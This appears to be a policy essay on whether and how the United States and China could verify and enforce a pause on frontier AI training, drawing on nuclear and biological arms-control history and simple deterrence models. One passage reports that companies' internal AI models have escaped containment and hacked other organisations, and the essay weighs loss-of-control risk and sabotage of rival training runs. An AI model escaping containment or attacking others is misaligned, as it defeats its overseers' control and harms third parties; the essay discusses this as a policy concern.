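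Bessent also described it in more than one way, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The wording matters because a warship's defences can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a person. The first version would seem to forbid that, whereas the last would not.

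The Chinese government's account is narrower still. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The article presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two men agreed, and doesn't mention military decisions. It does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations between the countries, so it doesn't leave out agreements altogether. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, briefed reporters that evening. According to HK01's *APEC·片|王毅總結記者會足本重溫* (2026), his opening statement covered the Trump-Xi meeting in one sentence about "strategic stability" and didn't mention AI.

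Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI* (張, 2026) reported that when the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

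The public record doesn't show whether the leaders did agree on this and the Chinese side preferred not to publish it, or whether Bessent turned Xi's general remark about human control into a specific military commitment. Bessent called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements, so he had some reason to make it sound firm. Either way, an American official who accused China of breaking the understanding could cite only another American official's interview.

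The two governments have made a clearer statement before. In November 2024, Xi and then-President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's written account of their meeting included this, and so did the Chinese account. Xi's government is therefore not opposed in principle to publishing a commitment on military AI. But the 2024 statement concerned one decision that both countries' leaders already wanted to keep for themselves, so they gave up little by making it. It had no start date, no definition of control and no way to check compliance.

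The same day in Shenzhen, after a three-way meeting with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, the leaders issued a joint declaration, which their governments did publish. The White House released the American version as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) found the three versions similar except for the order of the names. The four points in Xinhua's version, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concern the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, but not AI.

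A matching text is still not much of a commitment. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the declaration promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no date for it, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. Putting a promise in writing fixes its wording, but it still needs terms that a monitor can check.

### The incident channel and its two names

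Trump and Xi had made more progress at the White House in September, when they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Both governments acknowledge the dialogue, but they describe it differently. The US calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", a term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In the Chinese account, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said the two sides could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman later called it an "AI dialogue mechanism" that both sides had agreed to establish, according to 直新闻's *中美元首会晤后首场蓝厅记者会 记者们都在问什么？* (2026).

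The name hardly matters for a hotline, but it could decide what a pause covers. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but the word usually means a system far more capable than people. A pause on "superintelligence" could therefore be read as covering every large training run or none of them, since a developer could say that no such system exists and that it isn't building one.

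In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen meeting was meant to advance the dialogue. A week later, the two sides still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

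Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA after the September summit that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably have to employ technical staff to handle the reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA after the summit, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

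A pause has the same domestic requirement, because a government can't credibly promise that its companies will stay under a limit if it doesn't know what they are training. But the channel would not cover most violations of a pause, because a forbidden training run that goes smoothly is not an incident. The channel also depends on a state being willing to admit what it has, since the state would have to reveal a secret military programme to warn others about an accident in it.

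As of early December, neither government appears to have published the outcome of a November session of the dialogue, though officials may have discussed AI safety in private. The leaders have been quicker to show results on trade. China's commerce ministry announced that a new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

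### Why leaders leave restraint unwritten

An unwritten understanding is easier to abandon than a written one, because a leader can stop observing it without notice or explanation if circumstances change. That freedom may make the leader more willing to hold back in the first place, particularly when nobody knows how fast the technology will advance.

States may also be reluctant to acknowledge a pause because doing so could reveal military secrets. A government that promises to have a person make certain military decisions has to say which decisions those are, and a rival may learn which ones it has handed to machines. A promise to stop training military models would confirm that the armed forces had been training them.

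Leaders also have to justify an agreement at home. On the same visit to Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported. A remark by the Treasury secretary was easy to ignore, but a signed limit on American AI would have been awkward to explain the next day. A treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. The Chinese government might not want to be seen accepting limits from a country that is restricting its access to chips.

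An unacknowledged pause is convenient for states, but nobody can say what would count as a violation, so a government that suspects its rival of one can't prove it. Without an agreed scope, the two sides may limit different things. Without a start date, nobody knows whether a training run already under way has to stop. And if they haven't agreed on a baseline, meaning what each side had at the start, there is nothing to compare a later count with.

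Starting with a vague statement still has some merit. Ozimek notes that the Shenzhen declaration's line that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" echoes a US-Soviet statement of November 1985. Two years after that statement, the same governments signed the INF Treaty, which placed inspectors at factory gates. But officials still had to negotiate the details in between. When the line was revived in 2026, New START had been expired for nine months and no replacement was under negotiation.

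### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers of the 1950s tried to pause testing through public statements, without a treaty. On 22 August 1958 the US president, Dwight Eisenhower, offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The British government made a similar offer, and the talks opened in Geneva on 31 October.

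Because the start date was known in advance, the United States hurried through a last series of tests in Nevada that ended the day before. The Soviet government had announced a suspension in March but resumed testing in the autumn, arguing that the other two countries had never stopped. It tested again on 1 and 3 November, after the American start date. Eisenhower said on 7 November that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold back for the time being, so the restraint survived.

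At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, though he promised to announce any resumption beforehand. The Soviet government had said that it would not test unless the Western powers did. That promise depended on which countries counted as Western powers. In February 1960 France, which had joined neither pledge, tested its first bomb. The Soviet Union could later cite the French tests as grounds for resuming its own, even though Britain and the United States had not tested during the pause.

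The meaning of "test" was also unclear. During the moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, carried out about 35 experiments that produced a small amount of nuclear fission. The fission in each released less energy than a pound of TNT, according to a history by Thorn and Westervelt that the laboratory published in 1987. The government treated these as safety experiments, not weapons tests, and kept them secret. That reading was reasonable, but the two sides had not agreed on it. A compute pause would face the same kind of dispute over whether small training runs count, and whether adapting an old model counts as training.

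The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. More than 50 tests followed in about two months. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told weapons scientists of the decision in July, while the Geneva talks were still going on. The United States tested underground within two weeks but didn't resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962, so the Soviet Union gained months by preparing quietly.

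The moratorium was declared only in speeches, but it prevented tests by its three participants for almost three years. That success depended heavily on how easy the tests were to detect. Large explosions in the air spread radioactive debris that other countries could collect, so each side could see that the other had stopped. The negotiators in Geneva disagreed mainly about small underground explosions, which were difficult to distinguish from earthquakes. Training runs are more like the underground explosions, because satellites can't show when the chips in a data centre start one.

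### The reciprocal reductions of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching steps eight days later. By comparison, the two countries had spent nine years negotiating START, the treaty on longer-range weapons they had signed that July.

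Unlike the Shenzhen understanding, these announcements specified which types of weapon each side would withdraw and from where, and they expressly applied to the armed forces. By July 1992 Bush could report that the American withdrawals were complete. The United States later dismantled more than 2,000 warheads from its artillery and short-range missiles.

However, neither side published a count of its tactical weapons, and they agreed on no inspections. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 ran from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000. Russia later said it had cut its stock to no more than a quarter of the Soviet level. A quarter of the Soviet stock could be anywhere from 3,000 to about 5,500 warheads, so even if that was true, the remaining number was uncertain by thousands.

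The United States and Russia had no shared standard for a breach either. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not fully met its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the reductions were a matter of goodwill, not an obligation. After 13 years, the two governments still disagreed about whether Russia had been bound.

This mattered less than it might have because the United States was giving up weapons it no longer much wanted, and Bush was more afraid of losing track of Soviet warheads as the Soviet Union broke up than of being cheated. He would have gained from the exchange even if the Soviets had only partly reciprocated. But a state that stopped frontier training would be giving up something it wanted, and a rival that kept training might gain a lot. The success of 1991 is therefore weak evidence that two states could pause AI in the same way.

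A government could, however, acknowledge that a pause covers its armed forces without saying what any particular base does. The US Navy took a similar approach to nuclear weapons. It had long refused to confirm or deny whether a given ship carried them. After withdrawing them from surface ships, it said its general policy was not to deploy them there, but still refused to discuss individual ships. A government could likewise declare that no military site will train a model above the limit. Inspectors would still need a way to check this.

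| Case | What the statements limited | Start date | Were armed forces covered? | Agreed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | nuclear weapons tests, with no agreed minimum size | 31 October for two of the three states | yes | none needed to notice a large test |
| Reductions, 1991 | named types of weapon | on announcement, with few deadlines | yes, by type of unit | none |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | machine control over nuclear use | none | yes | none |
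| Incident channel, September 2026 | nothing | not public | not stated | none |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | "any" military decisions or only major ones | none | yes, in the American account only | none |

### Would the two governments slow down at all?

Better drafting won't help if the governments don't want to slow down. Trump has been clearest that he doesn't. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he called superintelligence "almost completely good", though with some bad elements to watch. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's, but Xi called for cooperation on safety, not a slowdown. Wang Yi has proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat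 calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He also wants AI to promote common prosperity, but a government can support all of this and still build larger models.

Bessent treated the understanding on human control as separate from competition, and said American laboratories had to maintain their lead. The US government acted on that view in the week of the summit. It issued an interim rule that tightened scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chinese negotiators might well see a proposal to limit compute as another attempt to preserve the American lead.

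Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the modest results in September may be close to as much as the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, he says, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That gap affects what kind of pause each might accept. If both had to stop at the current American frontier, Chinese developers could keep training until they reached it, which might take 6 to 14 months on ChinaTalk's estimates. The United States would then lose most of its lead in models. If the pause froze the number of chips instead, the United States would keep its much larger share of the world's computing power, and China would have reason to refuse. A deal might combine the two limits, but neither government has publicly proposed one.

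Others see more room for agreement. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also warns, in the rest of its title, against counting them out. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, suggests that both countries first share information about risks, then have independent auditors test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. He argues that each country would otherwise ban the other's models, at a cost to its own companies. This could plausibly lead to common safety standards, but it would slow development only if some models failed the tests.

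Some American politicians support a pause. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She doesn't speak for the administration or a majority, but positions can change after a shock. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that fatal mistakes by military AI would recur until one was bad enough to make everyone reconsider.

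As of early December 2026, an agreed slowdown looks unlikely in the near term. But if the governments suddenly changed their minds, they might announce something within days, as Bush and Gorbachev did, so it helps to know beforehand what the announcement would have to include.

### What a declaration must contain

A usable declaration needs a measurable limit, such as "No organisation under our authority will train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, counting all the training it has ever had." This gives inspectors a number to check, which "We will pause superintelligence" does not. Counting all of a model's training also prevents a developer from evading the limit by dividing one run into several. The declaration also has to specify how to count operations at different precisions, whether it limits inference, and the numbers for any caps on chips or clusters.

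A pause needs a start date and a rule for training runs already under way. If it forbids only new runs, a developer with 100,000 H100s could start the day before and continue for 90 days, reaching about 3 × 10^26 FLOP without breaking the rule. Requiring every run to stop when it reaches the compute limit would prevent this. Each side should also record the chips, largest models and unfinished runs it has on the start date. Otherwise, when an unfamiliar model appears later, it may be unclear whether its owner trained it before the pause or in violation of it.

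A state has to name every facility it declares, at least to the other party. Its declaration should also say that the limit applies everywhere else, including to chips that the state's developers rent abroad. If the promise covered only the listed facilities, a rival that discovered a secret one could prove that the state had concealed it, but not that the state had broken its promise.

The declaration must state whether the limit applies to the armed forces, intelligence agencies and the companies that work for them. If it exempts them, it should give the maximum number of chips they may use. Putting even an unwelcome exemption in writing is safer, because the other side can then decide whether to accept it. If the text doesn't mention military sites, each government will probably assume that only its own are exempt. Each government should also publish the same text in both languages, and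 confirm that it has received the other's declaration and accepts that the other's pause has begun.

Finally, each government has to name an office to answer questions and set a deadline for the answers. 100,000 H100s would need about a month to reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP, so a reply within a week could still arrive before they got there. They would pass a limit of 10^24 within hours, and by then an answer would mostly confirm what had already happened. The office also needs authority to get answers from the military. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier responsible for the economy, have led the AI dialogue so far, and neither is in charge of military data centres.

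## Judging a suspected breach and deterring one

Inspectors will rarely catch a forbidden training run in progress, even when a state has declared exactly what it will and won't do. They are more likely to find evidence that could have an innocent explanation, such as chips missing from the register or a large electricity load at a supposed warehouse. A government then has to judge how likely a breach is and decide how to respond before it knows whether one occurred.

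### From a sign to a probability

How much a sign should change a government's mind depends on how often it appears when states cheat and when they don't. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a rival is cheating, and a certain sign appears in 60% of cheating cases and 5% of honest ones. In 1,000 such cases, the sign would appear in 60 of the 100 that involve cheating and 45 of the 900 that don't. Since 60 of the 105 cases with the sign involve cheating, officials who see it should raise their estimate from 10% to 57%.

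The calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds of cheating are 1 to 9, and the sign is 12 times as common among cheats, so the new odds are 12 to 9. A second, independent sign of equal strength multiplies them by 12 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. If officials look for the first sign and don't find it, the chance of cheating falls from 10% to about 4.5%.

| Chance of cheating beforehand | After one sign | After two independent signs | If the first sign is absent |
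|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 59% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 57% | 94% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 92% | 99% | 30% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why two honest governments can disagree about the same evidence. After one sign of a breach, a government that trusted the suspect will still think it is probably innocent, while a government that thought guilt and innocence equally likely will be almost sure it is guilty.

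The jump to 94% also depends on the signs being independent. Suppose the second sign is a thermal image of a building that already looks like a data centre from above. If, among sites that showed the first sign, 80% of the cheating ones and 50% of the honest ones also look hot, the image raises the chance of cheating only from 57% to 68%.

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it could have detected a breach. If the suspected site would hold 100 chips, a satellite pass over the region provides almost no reassurance, because a site that small has no distinctive outward sign.

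A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. If 90% of cheating states would keep inspectors out of a military data centre, but so would 60% of honest states with other secrets to protect, a refusal raises a 10% chance of cheating to only 14%. American officials gave too much weight to this kind of evidence in Iraq.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a suspicion can last under a treaty without inspectors. President Richard Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in 1969 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, which took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but has no inspection system. A country that suspects another can ask for consultations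 or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention but still secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines and vaccines.

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began falling ill with anthrax, and at least 68 died. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that workers at Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city, had complained of clogged filters and neglected maintenance. In November a Russian magazine reported that an explosion at a military facility had released deadly bacteria. Soviet authorities denied it. In June 1980 they blamed contaminated meat from illegal market stalls and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Senior officers knew of the accident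 at the time but did not tell city officials or the Defence Ministry in Moscow, so some officials who first denied it may have believed their denials.

The meat story was plausible, since livestock catch anthrax and people can catch it from infected meat. Even proof of an accident at Compound 19 would not have proved a breach, because the convention allows defensive research. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes a long record of such research by Soviet scientists, including a live anthrax vaccine that the state licensed for people in 1953. Autopsies could have shown whether the victims had inhaled the bacteria or eaten them, and a map of their movements could have shown whether they had been downwind of the site. But the Soviet government controlled the bodies, the hospital records and access to the city.

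Western experts argued about the outbreak through the 1980s. In 1988 Soviet doctors gave American scientists details of the cases but still blamed meat. Insiders then exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described what the organisation really did. Ken Alibek, one of its most senior managers, left for the United States in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. An American-led team then worked in the city and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19 on the same day.

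The question stayed open for 13 years after the outbreak, by which time the convention had been in force for 17. The admission didn't end the suspicion. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that in 2025 the US government was still accusing Russia of violating the convention, and that Russia accuses the United States of the same.

The case is discouraging for anyone relying on informants. Biopreparat and the military institutes employed tens of thousands of people. Even if only 10,000 of them knew the purpose of their work, one senior defection in the first 14 years of the treaty works out to about 0.0007% per person per year, about 1/700 of the 0.5% leak rate used earlier to illustrate how large secret projects get exposed. One defector is too few to establish a rate, and the Soviet Union made it unusually hard to leave, but a closed state could plausibly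 keep a large AI project secret for years.

Physical evidence may also last longer in biology than in computing. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, published in 2016, gives the genome of the bacterium from victims' tissue. An operator can erase the record of a training run in minutes, and would then need to hide only the finished model.

### When cheating pays

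A government would rather deter a breach than investigate one. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, compared with complying, and let L be what it loses if caught. If the chance of getting caught is p, cheating is worth this much on average:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

p > G / (G + L)

A detection probability above 20% is enough to deter a state with L = 4 and G = 1. For a second state with the same penalty but G = 6, the probability has to exceed 60%. If the chance of detection were only 20%, rivals would need to raise L from 4 to more than 24 to deter the second state.

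A verification system that is good enough for one treaty may be inadequate for another, because the gains from cheating differ. A state with thousands of nuclear warheads gains little from hiding a few more, but it might gain far more from hiding a forbidden AI model. In a Lawfare essay, philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib write that winning the AI race may bring "absolute, unassailable military dominance", while coming second could mean annihilation in a war. They think the race is a mistake. But officials who expect such dominance will place a very high value on cheating and assume that their rivals do too, so each side will demand stronger verification before it joins a pause.

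Weak verification may also lead more states to cheat. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a future in which AI helps states build nuclear weapons secretly and also helps others detect them. If detection falls far behind, two or three more states may decide to try, partly because they fear their rivals already have. In the most extreme scenario, this more than triples the ten-year risk, and the chance of undetected proliferation reaches 76%. In the mildest scenario, it makes no difference. The model's inputs are assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible for AI as well. A government judging a suspected breach should start with a probability above 10% if it knows its own monitoring is poor.

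False accusations weaken deterrence too, because a state that might be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. With G = 1 and L = 4, if honest states face a 20% chance of punishment, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 20% to 36%. Inspectors therefore can't make up for poor detection simply by accusing more readily.

### Detecting a breach in time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, from the start of a breach, to reach the capability the pause was meant to prevent. If other states detect the breach after that, they may still punish it, but they are too late to prevent the capability, and a state with a decisive new weapon may be hard to punish. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for early and reliable warning signs, so that other states learn of a breach before the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage.

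Governments have to detect a breach early enough to act on it. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s can complete in 29 days. If the first sign appears after 10 days, a second appears 10 days later, governments need a week to agree on a response, and carrying it out takes another week, they finish five days after the training run ends.

For the same reason, a detection rate means little without a time limit. Suppose monitors have a 90% chance of finding a breach within two years, and their chance of finding a still-hidden breach is the same every month. They then have only a 44% chance of finding it within six months and a 9% chance within one month. With L = 4, a 9% chance deters only states that would gain less than about 0.4.

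*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how this time limit changes during a pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. That is longer than its six-month lag because much of its earlier progress came from copying a leader that kept improving, and the gain from copying fades as the gap closes. The later the follower resumes, the more hardware it has and the less time it needs to catch up.

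Gan also gives each country a value for every outcome. In these units, the follower gains 0.7 by cheating undetected and loses 1.5 if the leader finds out in time and restarts its own programme. Deterring the follower therefore requires at least a 32% chance of timely detection. The table shows how quickly monitoring must work to keep that chance constant.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Longest average time to a finding that still deters |
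|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

The averages are longer than the catch-up times because findings come at random, and a one-in-three chance of an early finding is enough. But faster monitoring costs more. In Gan's example, after month 18.9, monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

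At this level of deterrence, a follower that miscalculates and cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, but neither country would pay for even twice as much.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader, though six months behind, would catch up even sooner, in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

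The dates are much less certain than the mechanism. Gan chose the countries' values for illustration, and the model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. It also treats being overtaken at the frozen level as decisive, although in the same simulation a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's breakout therefore matters this much only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war. The calculation still suggests that a pause should restrict chip production as well as training, since growing hardware shortens the catch-up time. Better algorithms would shorten it too, even with the same number of chips.

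If the breakout time were only hours, no inspection team could respond in time. Aarne and Petrie argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that an agreement based only on verification would become unstable and dangerous if a short, large violation could bring a decisive advantage. Chips that block forbidden work would be safer than chips that only report it. But the blocking chips would have to withstand attacks by states, and no existing ones are known to do so.

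### Whether a cheat would fear its own system

These calculations assume that a state wants the AI it is secretly building, but the state may instead fear losing control of it. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, sees this as a reason for the United States and China to slow down together, particularly since companies' internal models have escaped containment and hacked other organisations. AI Frontiers expects the Chinese government to have strong incentives to accept a mutual slowdown if the United States offers to open its own AI development to audits.

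Fear of this kind reduces the expected gain from cheating. Suppose a successful secret project is worth 6 and losing control of the system is worth −20. With a 10% chance of losing control, the expected gain is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4. If L is still 4, the detection probability required to deter cheating falls from 60% to 46%. With a 20% chance of losing control, the required probability falls to 17%. Above about 23%, the expected gain is negative even with no chance of detection.

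This is the most hopeful argument for a pause between rivals, but it depends on what the secret project's leaders believe. They may trust their own engineers more than anyone else's. They may also expect their rival to build the system anyway, in which case holding back would not protect them.

In Gan's model, fear of a dangerous race can also keep the leading state from responding to a breach by the follower. The leader's threat is to restart its own AI development. If racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in one of Gan's scenarios, the leader would rather wait than restart, even after it discovers a breach. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after about six months. By month 10.4, however, the agreement has become too expensive to monitor.

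A low risk creates the opposite problem. When racing carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, countries can credibly threaten to restart from the first day, but they value the pause so little that they abandon it almost immediately. The fear of losing control therefore helps most when governments have a response other than racing that they would be willing to carry out.

### Questions and challenge inspections

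The more harm a mistaken response would do, the surer a government needs to be before it responds. If responding to a real breach brings a benefit B, and responding to an imaginary one does harm K, a response is worthwhile when the chance of a breach exceeds K / (K + B). K might be a tenth of B for a polite question, which makes the threshold about 9%, and ten times B for an attack on a data centre, which makes it about 91%. A single sign that puts the chance of a breach at 57% would therefore justify a demanding inspection but not such an attack.

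Consultation takes little effort and can clear up honest mistakes, such as a shipment registered twice. But it also warns a cheat, who can use the breakout time to prepare an answer. The Soviet reply about contaminated meat took more than a year to arrive, and outsiders couldn't check it. A pause would need deadlines for answers, and the suspect would have to hand over records that inspectors could check against other evidence.

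Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections among the ways to find hidden chips. Their value depends on speed, and the five days that can pass before inspectors get in under the Chemical Weapons Convention would be far too long for computing. A state can also refuse entry. An agreement could treat refusal itself as a breach, so that other governments would not have to prove what was in the building. Governments with military secrets would be reluctant to sign such an agreement unless they could satisfy inspectors in some other way.

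### Sanctions and throttling

If inspectors confirm a breach, other states can impose economic sanctions. Scher and colleagues also mention sanctions as a way to persuade reluctant countries to join. Large trading countries have a lot to lose, so L could be high, but other governments have to be willing to impose the sanctions and bear the cost.

Recent experience suggests that a breach may go unpunished even when it is detected. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that during 2025 the Trump administration refrained from imposing new sanctions or export controls in response to Chinese cyberespionage that US officials knew about, because it feared upsetting a fragile trade truce.

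If punishment follows detection only half the time, and a state that goes unpunished keeps its gains, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating doubles. With L = 4, it rises from 20% to 40% when G = 1. When G = 6, it would have to be 120%, so even perfect detection would not deter the state.

Sanctions also hurt both sides. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes China's retaliation in the 2025 trade war as massive and effective, and says that Trump backed down. *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit* (Chu, Reuters, 2026) reports that China has since gained more ways to retaliate. China could use them to punish an American breach, which matters because the United States has most of the world's AI chips. But it could also use them to deter the United States from punishing a Chinese breach.

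Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose a more targeted form of pressure. They argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. The threat is meant to bring China into an agreement, but the United States could also use it to keep China in one. Advanced chips are an obvious target because the United States and its allies control most of the supply, and having fewer chips would also slow a Chinese breakout.

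China may not want American chips badly enough to be deterred by the threat of losing them. When the US government reopened sales of H200 chips, it imposed a volume limit and a 25% charge. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million of the chips, yet their government indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). Smuggling shows that Chinese developers still want American chips, but their government is harder to threaten if it is willing to go without them to build up its own industry.

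The threat to restrict chips also has to depend on whether China complies. If Chinese leaders expect the United States to restrict chips whatever they do, they lose nothing more by cheating. American policy gives them little assurance that complying would prevent restrictions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes US technology controls as torn between making deals with China and strict enforcement, and says a middle course is more likely than either.

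Finally, once a country carries out a threat of sanctions, it has less left to threaten. McFaul argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that China would have less to lose from invading Taiwan if it were independent of the American economy. Similarly, a country that has already lost access to foreign chips and markets has less to lose from breaking a pause, so gradual restrictions with a clear way to get them lifted probably deter better than a complete cut-off. Sanctions also take months or years to hurt, and the country keeps any model it has already trained.

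### The threat of sabotage

Sabotage can take effect faster than sanctions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can deter one another from seeking AI dominance if they threaten to disable any project that gets close to it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on a rival's training runs, and could go as far as physical attacks on data centres. They think this threat already exists and that governments should make it clearer and more stable.

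In the deterrence condition, sabotage lowers the chance that a cheat keeps G, so it can work even if the cheat doesn't fear punishment. It also doesn't require the suspect's permission. If both governments already fear such attacks, a verified pause gives them a safer way to reassure each other. AI Frontiers makes the related argument that an unrestrained race risks military escalation as states try to sabotage each other's systems.

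Critics of the strategy say the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has agreed how advanced an AI project must be to justify attacking it, and a rival may not be able to tell how advanced a project is. The attacker also has to strike first, often on uncertain evidence. Even if two signs of a breach make it 94% likely, about one in 17 attacks based on such evidence would hit an innocent state, possibly one with nuclear weapons.

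An attack may also fail to stop the project. Sabotage can disable chips only at sites the attacker knows about, and a state that has copied its weights elsewhere can resume training once it has enough chips. If attacks become likely, states will spread their data centres out, put them underground and keep their locations secret, which makes a pause harder to verify. A secret cyberattack that delays a suspicious run for a few weeks could still help if it gave inspectors time to find out what the run was. The threat of bombing is much less believable, because a government that carried it out might start the war it was trying to avoid.

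### Leaving the agreement

A state that thinks its partner is cheating can also leave the treaty. Under general treaty law, if one side seriously breaches a two-party treaty, the other may suspend or end it. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw without proving a breach. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, surveyed how major agreements on weapons and the environment can end. None of those he examined includes a way for the parties to tell that the agreement has achieved its purpose and can end. They mainly cover what happens when one party wants to leave early.

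| Agreement | Notice required | Use of the withdrawal clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
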